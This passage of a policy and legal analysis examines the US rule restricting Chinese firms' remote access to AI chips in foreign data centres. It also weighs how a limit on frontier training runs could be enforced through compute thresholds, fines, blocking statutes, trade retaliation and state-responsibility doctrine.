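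BIS will consider each licence application case by case, so it could approve a large Chinese training run if the government wanted to.

### The threshold of 12 million

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At the dense speeds used for the invented run, a B200 has 36,000 TPP in both the 16-bit format (2,250 × 16) and the 8-bit format (4,500 × 8). Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the ambiguity about number formats that affects a limit on total operations.

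A data centre's total is the sum of the figures for its individual chips, so:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips
- 15,000 chips × 36,000 = 540,000,000 TPP
- 540,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 45 times the threshold

INF Tech's 2,304 chips are about seven times the threshold if each is counted as a B200. The cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia is 108 times the threshold.

The threshold is far below what frontier training needs. The table compares it with two figures from the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier attempt by BIS to control chips worldwide. The last column uses the same assumptions as the invented run, including 40% utilisation.

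| Amount of computing power | TPP | Equivalent in B200 chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule: licence needed above this | 12,000,000 | 333 | 10.6 years |
| Diffusion Rule: yearly allowance for one small customer | 26,900,000 | 747 | 4.7 years |
| Diffusion Rule: notice to BIS before certain larger shipments | 253,000,000 | 7,028 | 183 days |
| The invented run | 540,000,000 | 15,000 | 86 days |

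*NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, an official notice about the Diffusion Rule's small-customer allowance, described such quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The new threshold is less than half that allowance, so it will affect many companies that only want to adjust an existing model or serve users. The benefit is that a developer that hid several small rentals from BIS would still be far short of the computing power needed for a frontier run.

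A developer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work between data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Even counted separately, each half of the invented run would be more than 22 times the threshold. The developer would need to divide its 15,000 chips among at least 46 unlinked sites to stay below it everywhere. Training a single model would then require connecting the sites, which is slow over long distances and might make them linked data centres. It is less clear how the rule would apply if the customer connected them without any of the operators knowing.

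BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, was published in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required licences for chips throughout the world, with easier terms for close allies and limits on quantities for most other countries. It also placed controls on the weights of some of the most advanced unpublished models. A law firm's summary, reproduced by JD Supra, shows that BIS already had rentals in mind, since buyers in some shipments had to promise not to pass the chips on to other countries, including by renting them out over the cloud.

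The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it. The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips countries could have, whereas the new rule restricts customers mainly by where their parent company is. A Brazilian or Indian developer might have reached the old limits but is not subject to the new rule's threshold for rentals.

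### Rentals that were already running

Data centres that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The invented training run also takes 90 days, so a Chinese developer already renting from one of these data centres on 19 November could start the run that day and finish it before the deadline.

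BIS and the industry disagree about whether some of these older rentals were legal. BIS describes the new rule as a "logical extension" of a licence requirement that already applied to chips "for" companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies received them. Morrison Foerster call the rule's statements about earlier data centre deployments significant but "contestable".

The disagreement is probably about what "for" means. Chips bought by a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary are plainly for a Chinese company, but chips that Indosat buys to own and operate itself are arguably for Indosat, even though it ordered them only after INF Tech had signed a contract to use them. Under a broad reading, the sale to Indosat would have needed a licence all along. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, which companies had relied on.

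The argument predates the new rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had left an apparent opening for Chinese companies to acquire advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS said in guidance that the licence requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed. Holland & Knight (2026) note that BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips until further notice, without defining the term. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) adds that BIS pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing their own violations, which may mean it plans to investigate past sales.

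This uncertainty has drawbacks for a state that relies on suppliers to enforce a training limit. A vague threat of liability can make operators cautious, but it may also discourage them from keeping records or coming forward. An operator that discloses an old rental to get a new licence could be giving BIS evidence against itself.

### Five countries and a warning to the rest

The second main part of the rule, which concerns smuggling, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the required reports are made. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes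 these reports as monthly.

If C is Malaysia and D is not the United States, the operator from D must apply for a licence to import the chips, even if it will rent them only to Malaysian hospitals. This favours American cloud companies over local competitors and would, over time, put more of the region's computing power under operators whom the US government can command directly. Japan, Australia and European countries are not among the five, but the rule on rentals still applies to data centres there. Moonshot enquired about 8,000 chips in Europe, about 24 times the threshold.

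The Super Micro prosecution shows why BIS worries about diversion. The intermediary in that case bought servers worth about as much as the 36,000-chip cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia. The effectiveness of a control on sales depends on how well the seller knows where the goods end up, and the accused in this case include a co-founder of Super Micro.

BIS also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more licences for chips, or downgrade their general status under US export law. It could also place individual foreign companies on the Entity List or temporarily cut off their supplies. These measures resemble the trade penalty in the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, but here one government sets the standard, judges compliance and chooses the punishment. BIS promises only to "consider"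 these measures, so each would need a political decision.

Enforcement has been slow and has needed help from host countries. According to a joint statement quoted by the Associated Press, the Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents made on-site checks with Singapore's police. In November 2026 the treasury secretary was still complaining that the department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. A developer could have completed several 90-day training runs in that time.

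Still, the rule seems to have affected business within weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a sudden threat to methods Chinese developers had long relied on. These are early signs, and some of the delayed business may resume under licences. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies may move training back to China and do more inference abroad, which would reverse the pattern data centre staff described to Caijing.

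### One state's power

The most common objection is that this gives one country power over everyone else's computers. Neither C nor D agreed to the rule, and their companies must apply to Washington for permission to do business with each other. Supporters can reply that nobody has to buy American technology, and that buyers know it comes with conditions. This reply is less persuasive for chips already in C, which their owner bought under different rules, and for buyers who have no other supplier.

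The power serves American policy towards China, which changes. BIS says the rule will undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. It doesn't claim that large training runs are dangerous regardless of who does them. The government has also used its export controls in negotiations. In autumn 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China agreed in exchange to suspend its own new export controls on rare earths. Two months later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China.

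BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote access rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A limit on dangerous training would be fragile if its enforcement depended on how trade talks were going. But a government that has traded export controls for minerals could also trade them for a Chinese commitment to limit training.

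China can punish companies that comply with US rules. Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks* (2026) reports an official American warning that six new Chinese decrees could expose companies to penalties in China for obeying US law, and their employees to restrictions on travel into or out of the country. Parker Poe says European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid companies to collect the ownership information that BIS wants for checks under the Entity List rule. The operator in C would then have to choose which government to obey. An operator that needs Nvidia's next chips would probably obey Washington, but one with a large business in China might not.

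This control may also weaken. The chips already abroad will work for years, and Export Law Blog compares controlling access to them with closing the barn after the horses have left. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China itself. If that figure refers to the servers' own consumption, those chips could carry out about 55 training runs like the hypothetical one at once.

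Chinese chips are a longer-term threat to this approach because they can be useful without matching Nvidia's. A developer could do the same run in the same 90 days with 45,000 chips a third as fast as the B200, if they worked together as efficiently. It would need more electricity and better networking, but no American licence for Nvidia chips. The United States has tried to extend its authority to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips without permission could violate US export law, since their makers had probably used American technology illegally. China's commerce ministry replied that companies that enforced the warning might break Chinese law. American officials can do little about Ascend chips in a Chinese data centre, where neither the operator nor the host has reason to comply.

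### Using the same controls for a shared limit

The method need not single out Chinese companies. BIS already attaches detailed conditions to licences. For certain chips sold to China, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A licence could also require the buyer to refuse any company, whatever its nationality, a training run above 10^26 operations unless an international body had approved it. The operator in C would have accepted that condition when it bought the chips, and would still be bound by it even if C permitted the run.

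At present, if A were the United States, its developer could rent all 15,000 chips in C and train a model far above the limit, and the rule on rentals would not apply. Making the rule depend on the size of the run, instead of where the customer is headquartered, would fix this for chips abroad. BIS might be able to make this change without a new law, because the 2018 Act allows export controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy. But it would have to explain how a run by a friendly company threatens national security or foreign policy interests.

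Chips inside the United States are harder to control. Export law does not cover a chip that an American company buys and uses at home, so a limit that relied only on export licences would restrict other countries but not the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Other governments would have good reason to reject it. Congress would have to pass a domestic limit, and foreign governments would need some way to check that American companies obeyed it.

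They would also want a way to respond if the companies did not. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some means, because they host ASML and TSMC and have undisputed authority over exports from their territory. If they made supplies conditional on respect for the limit, Washington would no longer have sole control. But neither government could easily carry out such a threat, because Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

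Nuclear export rules offer a partial model. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States and China, agreed in 1992 to supply most countries only if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers are exempt. The United States has let the agency inspect some of its civil plants since 1980, but excludes those it considers important to national security. A similar exemption would defeat a limit on AI training, because the largest runs would probably take place in the exempt countries.

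## The case that companies will avoid any limits states agree

Control by hosts, home countries or chip suppliers works only if some government is willing to give up money or power to stop a training run. Sceptics doubt that enough governments will do so once runs become valuable. They also expect governments to refuse serious limits because each will foresee that others would fail to enforce them.

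### From one company's gain to no agreement

The argument has four steps:

1. A company can gain a great deal from a run above the limit, and it gains even more if its competitors obey, because its model then has no equal.
2. At least one country with enough chips and electricity will host the run for the sake of the business.
3. The company's home state benefits too, through taxes, exports and military uses, so it does little to stop the run.
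4. Rival governments expect all this and refuse to hold back their own companies.

A host country can have a lot at stake. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report. Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Some of the business that the limits forbid may also go to companies whose home states never signed, as seems to have happened with foreign bribery.

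The fourth step can prevent an agreement even if nobody would have cheated. Suppose a rival state would gain a benefit *b* if everyone kept to the limit, but would suffer a loss *l* if it obeyed while A's company did not. Both are measured against a world with no limit. If the rival thinks A will comply with probability *q*, it should accept the limit only if:

- *q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *l*
- so *q* > *l* ÷ (*b* + *l*)

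If falling behind would be four times as bad as shared restraint would be good, the rival has to be more than 80% sure that A will restrain itself before it does the same. Few governments are that sure of a competitor without inspections.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They doubt that a moratorium on dangerous AI would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage. A state that saw a rival nearing dominance could disable the rival's training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, strike the data centre. This approach is poorly suited to rented computers, because a state that attacked the data centre in the example would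 be attacking C over something that A's company had done.

Noah Tan explains that a company might hide such a training run by spreading the work over several data centres, renting them through anonymous shell companies and using virtual private networks to disguise where its engineers are.

### States that will not and states that cannot

Some governments would let a forbidden training run go ahead because they want the model. Others would miss it because they lack the laws, inspectors or information to find it. Scholars of international law have argued for decades about which problem is more common.

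Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They traced many breaches to unclear wording, governments' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and the time societies take to change. They therefore preferred reporting, technical help and talks to sanctions, which they considered costly and rarely effective.

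A limit on training could go wrong in both of the first two ways. The invented rental yields 1.05 × 10^26 operations in a 16-bit format and twice that in an 8-bit one, so two honest governments could disagree about whether a similar run was legal. Malaysia is an example of the shortage of capacity. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Even the United States is short of capacity, as Noah Tan cites US Government Accountability Office assessments that checks on hardware exports already stretch BIS thin.

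George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied to the optimists in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They suspected that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They called an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A state gains more by cheating on a deep agreement, so deep agreements need stronger punishment to hold.

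By this measure, the depth of a training limit depends on what companies plan to do anyway. If no company planned to exceed 10^27 operations, they would all comply with a limit of 10^28 without changing their plans. A limit of 10^26 would be deep, since training a frontier model may already take well over that. Good compliance with the 10^28 limit would be little evidence that states would keep to the 10^26 one.

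The two problems need different remedies. Money and trained inspectors would help a government that cannot find large runs, but an unwilling government could accept both and still ignore the runs. It could also claim that it can't find them, to avoid blame. Other states could test that claim by offering to do the inspections themselves, as the certification body proposed by Trager and colleagues would. If C turned down free inspectors, it would look unwilling, although it might instead be protecting its tenants' secrets.

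### How large a fine would have to be

Suppose again that a forbidden run is worth $1 billion to the company, but the authorities have only a 20% chance of detecting it. If the company keeps the model even when caught, the fine must exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.2, or $5 billion, to deter the run.

The authorities might also take the model away. The company would then profit only in the 80% of cases in which it escapes, and the fine would have to exceed (0.8 × $1 billion) ÷ 0.2, or $4 billion. Losing the model always lowers the necessary fine by $1 billion, the value of the run, but that is a larger share of the fine when detection is better:

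| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the model | Fine needed if it loses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 80% | $1.25 billion | $250 million |
| 95% | $1.05 billion | $53 million |

Seizing the model adds little to deterrence when most violations go unnoticed. When the authorities catch most violations, seizure reduces the fine needed for deterrence to an amount that governments do impose. But seizure works only if the authorities find every copy of the weights.

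Most existing maximum fines are far below $5 billion. The table assumes a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales and uses the earlier estimate of $130 million for the rental.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act, civil | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | $260 million |
| US Export Control Reform Act, criminal | $1 million per violation, plus up to 20 years in prison for individuals | $1 million |
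| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | $1 million |

The civil fine under export law could be larger if officials counted the value of the chips. At the price of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, 15,000 chips would cost about $1.04 billion, and the maximum fine would be twice that, or about $2.1 billion. A prosecutor could also charge several violations. The EU's fine would reach $5 billion only for a company with sales of about $167 billion. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither the RAISE Act nor the EU Act forbids large training runs, so legislators did not set these fines to deter them.

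Penalties are usually lower than the maximum. In 2023 the American disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By the arithmetic above, a fine of twice the profit deters a company only if it expects to be caught at least half the time.

Cutting a company off from its suppliers can hurt much more than a fine. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the government lifted the ban that July after ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow. An AI developer that depends on Nvidia chips would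 be just as vulnerable, but the case also supports the sceptics, since the ban lasted only about three months.

### Laws against obeying foreign laws

A state can also obstruct foreign enforcement with a blocking statute. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, when the United States began to penalise foreign companies for certain dealings with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute lists particular American laws and bars European companies from complying with them, unless the European Commission grants an exception to prevent serious damage. European courts cannot enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws, and companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause them.

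The statute has had limited success. In 2018 the EU updated it to cover the American sanctions on Iran that President Trump was restoring, but the French oil company Total, which relied heavily on American banks, left Iran anyway. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled in the case of a German telecoms company that had cut off an Iranian bank. It held that the ban on complying with the sanctions applied even without an order from an American official, but it told the German court to weigh the losses the company might suffer if it had to keep serving the bank. The statute does not list American controls on chips, so an operator in Germany remains free to obey the remote access rule.

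China's newest rules are much broader. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued them on 7 April 2026. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* explains that they contain no fixed list of foreign laws. The justice ministry decides whether a foreign measure is improper and can then forbid anyone to help carry it out, with case-by-case exceptions. China may put foreigners who promote or implement such a measure on a list of "malicious entities", and can then freeze their assets and restrict their trade. Chinese companies can also sue for compensation.

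Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the rules also let the Chinese government regulate conduct abroad if there is a "sufficient nexus" with China.

Chinese officials quickly began using these powers. On 2 May the commerce ministry issued its first formal blocking order against American measures, under rules from 2021, according to Fangda Partners, a Chinese law firm. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the justice ministry applied the April rules that month to an EU investigation of Nuctech, which makes security scanners. The justice ministry ruled on JD.com in August.

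If the ministry declared the remote access rule improper, an operator in C could face a lawsuit in China for ending a Chinese developer's rental. White & Case warn that American law might not excuse the operator. But the April rules target measures that violate international law and harm Chinese interests, and a treaty that China had joined would be hard to describe that way. A dispute over such a treaty would more likely be about how another state enforced it.

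### Retaliation over minerals

China can respond with export controls, which are stronger than lawsuits. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they held at least half the shares. Ten days later China announced new export controls on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that some of these controls covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, much as American law covers foreign-made chips. A ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the BIS rule.

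China even copied the ownership test. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) notes that Chinese export regulations had never included a 50% rule before. Heavy American tariffs had also angered Beijing, so the BIS rule was not the only cause of the controls.

The one-year suspension of both measures took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The two governments have since extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports the extension for the American rule, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports it for the Chinese controls.

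China's response to the remote access rule has been milder so far. On 17 November 2026 its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but didn't settle the dispute over chips (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). On 24 November, China extended a separate pause on mineral controls until 27 January (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)).

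China sometimes carries out its threats. In August 2026 it responded to American restrictions on telecoms, drones and other products by tightening controls on its drone exports and barring six American entities from dealing with Chinese organisations, as China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports.

A government that enforces a training limit against a powerful state's company must therefore expect retaliation, and may back down. But the ability to retaliate could also support an agreement between the United States and China. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, according to Noah Tan, and the United States can withhold advanced chips. Each could punish the other for a serious breach, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought deep agreements needed this kind of threat.

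### How Malaysia and Singapore answered the remote access rule

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators on 18 November to comply with the American rule. AsiaOne reports that he promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". His response counts against the second step of the sceptics' argument, which is that host countries will protect their business.

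He was less accommodating about past violations. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that its data centres' tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and he wanted to see shipping records before acting: "We cannot simply accuse." But his government was investigating the local unit of Megaspeed, which denies helping anyone evade American controls. Malaysia was also preparing an advisory for operators about companies on American blacklists, according to Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

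Within hours of the announcement, Singapore said it was studying the US rule on AI chip exports, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to secure them "trusted access" to chips. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws, including export controls. But its home affairs ministry has complained that American investigators gave little help with Singapore's inquiry into servers, despite repeated requests. A host country that is willing to enforce limits may fail to do so because the country with the evidence does not share it.

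The cost of the rule may still cause resentment. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that the rule will raise costs for Thai data centres and give American cloud companies an advantage.

These early reactions are evidence against the claim that some host will always defy a limit. Malaysia gave way within two days, despite having a great deal of money at risk. However, it was responding to the United States, which controls its supply of chips. If the United States were the home state and wanted a forbidden training run to go ahead, nobody would put the same pressure on Malaysia.

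### Scarce chips and imperfect compliance

Supporters of limits reply that a frontier training run is much harder to hide or relocate than most corporate misconduct, because it needs scarce chips, a large power supply and skilled engineers, any of whom could report it. The United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, so an agreement between the two would leave companies few other countries in which to train. Noah Tan reports a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export, so companies could not easily turn to those for now.

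Sceptics can answer that faster chips will shrink the data centre needed for training, and that the two countries with the most computing power are also the most tempted to use it.

Several weak controls can add up to a stronger one. Suppose the host, the home state and the operator each have an independent 20% chance of detecting the run. The chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and the fine needed falls from $5 billion to about $2 billion. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because one convincing shell company might fool all three.

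A limit can be useful even if it only slows cheating. If the developer in the example could find only a cluster the size of INF Tech's, its 90-day run would take about 586 days. Other governments would have an extra 16 months to notice, and a rival that feared falling behind would have less reason to break the limit first.

Chayes and Chayes thought a treaty needed only an acceptable level of compliance, which varies with what is at stake. If states want time to develop safety methods, a limit that stops 19 of 20 forbidden training runs may give them most of what they want. But if a single model could do irreversible harm, one forbidden run could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

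## When a state is responsible for a training run by its company abroad

If the run in C goes ahead, another government may accuse A of breaking its promise. International law rarely treats a private company's conduct as an act of its home state, so the accusation would usually concern what A's own officials failed to do. A treaty can change this default, and the treaties on outer space and the deep seabed do so in different ways.

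### When a company's act counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its Articles on State Responsibility in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct breaches one of the state's international obligations and is attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own (University of Oslo, *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001).

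The Articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) affirmed that they apply to states' climate obligations. A court would have little reason to treat a promise about AI differently. The Articles don't set out what states must do or avoid, so if A has never accepted a limit on training, it probably has no obligation to breach.

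A state does not normally answer for what private people and companies do. Three articles make exceptions that could matter here:

- Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, while it is using that authority.
- Article 8 covers a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

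Training a commercial model is not an exercise of governmental authority, so Article 5 would seldom apply. Article 8 is more promising for a claimant, but the ICJ has set a high standard. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. It still refused to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

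By that standard, a written instruction from A to carry out the run would make it A's own act, but a subsidy or a minister's encouragement would not. A contract to buy the finished model is a harder case, since A wants the result but may have left the company to decide where and how to train.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state adopts as its own after the event. Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The ICJ held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to continue it. A would not adopt a training run merely because its president congratulated the developer. If A took over an unfinished run and ordered the engineers to complete it, A would probably be responsible at least from then on.

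### Failing to prevent what others do

Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in *Corfu Channel* (1949) because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had warned no one. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. It awarded Britain about £844,000.

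In *Corfu Channel*, the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines in its waters, because a foreign government cannot easily gather evidence inside another state's territory. The Court did not presume that Albania knew just because of where the mines were. A claimant against C could also use circumstantial evidence, such as satellite images of a data centre or records of chip shipments. The case is less helpful to a claimant against A, because the developer did not run the computation on A's territory.

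The Bosnia genocide judgment of 2007 is more useful against A. Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The ICJ applied the standard from *Nicaragua* and found that the massacre was not Serbia's own act, but it held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs, its leaders knew of a serious risk, and they did nothing to stop it.

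This was a duty of due diligence. Serbia had to use the means reasonably available to it, but it did not have to succeed. How much it had to do depended on its influence over the killers. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed. But the Court refused to award compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian action would have prevented the massacre.

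### Does the duty follow a company abroad?

Someone arguing that A must control its developer in C can point out that Serbia's duty depended on its influence and covered events outside its territory. A has more control over its developer than Serbia had over a foreign army, because A can question the directors, freeze the company's accounts and imprison people.

The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 offers some support for holding a state responsible for what its companies do abroad. HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* quotes the Court's statement that a state may be responsible if it fails to limit emissions by "private actors under its jurisdiction". In its broad sense, jurisdiction includes a state's authority over its own companies abroad.

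A fisheries case is closer to the example. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) advised a group of West African states on foreign fishing boats in their waters. According to vLex's *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, the tribunal said that a boat's flag state must take the necessary measures, including enforcement, to make the boat obey those states' laws. The flag state therefore has a duty of due diligence for private conduct in a zone where another state regulates the fishing.

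A's lawyers could answer each of these points. The ICJ said in 2007 that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a rule for every treaty that requires prevention. In the climate opinion, "jurisdiction" might mean little more than territory. The International Law Commission's separate articles of 2001 on preventing cross-border harm treat territory as the dominant test, which would make C the responsible state. Flag states have unusually complete authority over their ships and use it to support the coastal state's own rules, but C may have no rule against the run for A to support.

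Human rights law is also divided on whether states must regulate their companies' activities abroad. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that states are not generally required to do so, nor are they generally forbidden. Since then, UN committees that monitor human rights treaties have argued for a stronger duty.

A's lawyers have the better argument if the treaty mentions only A's territory, or if there is no treaty. A general duty to prevent harm would also require a foreseeable risk of serious harm to another state, which is hard to show for a model that nobody has used. If the treaty expressly covers A's companies wherever they train, most of these objections no longer apply, because A can fulfil the duty by issuing orders and imposing penalties at home.

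### Outer space: states answer for private companies

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is much clearer. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments and the United States wanted to allow private companies. As a compromise, Article VI makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

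Many space lawyers conclude that a private company's breach of the Outer Space Treaty counts as the state's own breach, however carefully the state supervised the company. Others read Article VI as a duty to supervise, which would be closer to due diligence. The treaty doesn't define "national activities", but governments have often included their companies' activities abroad. The United Kingdom's Outer Space Act 1986, for example, applied to British companies wherever they operated.

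In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies evaded its home regulator by launching four very small satellites on an Indian rocket. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites' radio transmissions, had refused permission because it feared that the satellites would be too small to track. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000 and accept closer oversight. If the satellites had broken the Outer Space Treaty, the United States would have been responsible even though it had refused permission, at least on the stricter reading of Article VI.

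Space law has separate rules on compensation. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching State" must pay for damage that its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. The term covers the state that launches the object, the state that procures the launch and the state whose territory or facility is used. If there are several launching states, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a victim could claim against both A and C without working out which had been more careless.

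States accepted these duties when there were few private space companies and most launches were visible from far away. A training run is easier to hide, so A would take a greater risk by making the same promise about AI.

### The deep seabed: what "ensure" requires

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 (UNCLOS) uses a more lenient rule for mining the seabed beyond national waters. A private company can get a mining contract from the International Seabed Authority only if its state of nationality sponsors it. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Article 139 gives states the responsibility to "ensure" that mining follows the rules.

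Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared damage claims it could never pay. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of ITLOS, what a sponsor had to do and when it would be liable.

In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber said that the duty to "ensure" compliance requires the sponsor to "deploy adequate means" and "do the utmost" to make the company comply, but not to guarantee that it does. The sponsor must adopt reasonably appropriate laws, regulations and administrative measures and keep them in force for as long as the contract lasts. A contract between the sponsor and the company is not enough. The measures may need to include active supervision, and the sponsor must keep them under review.

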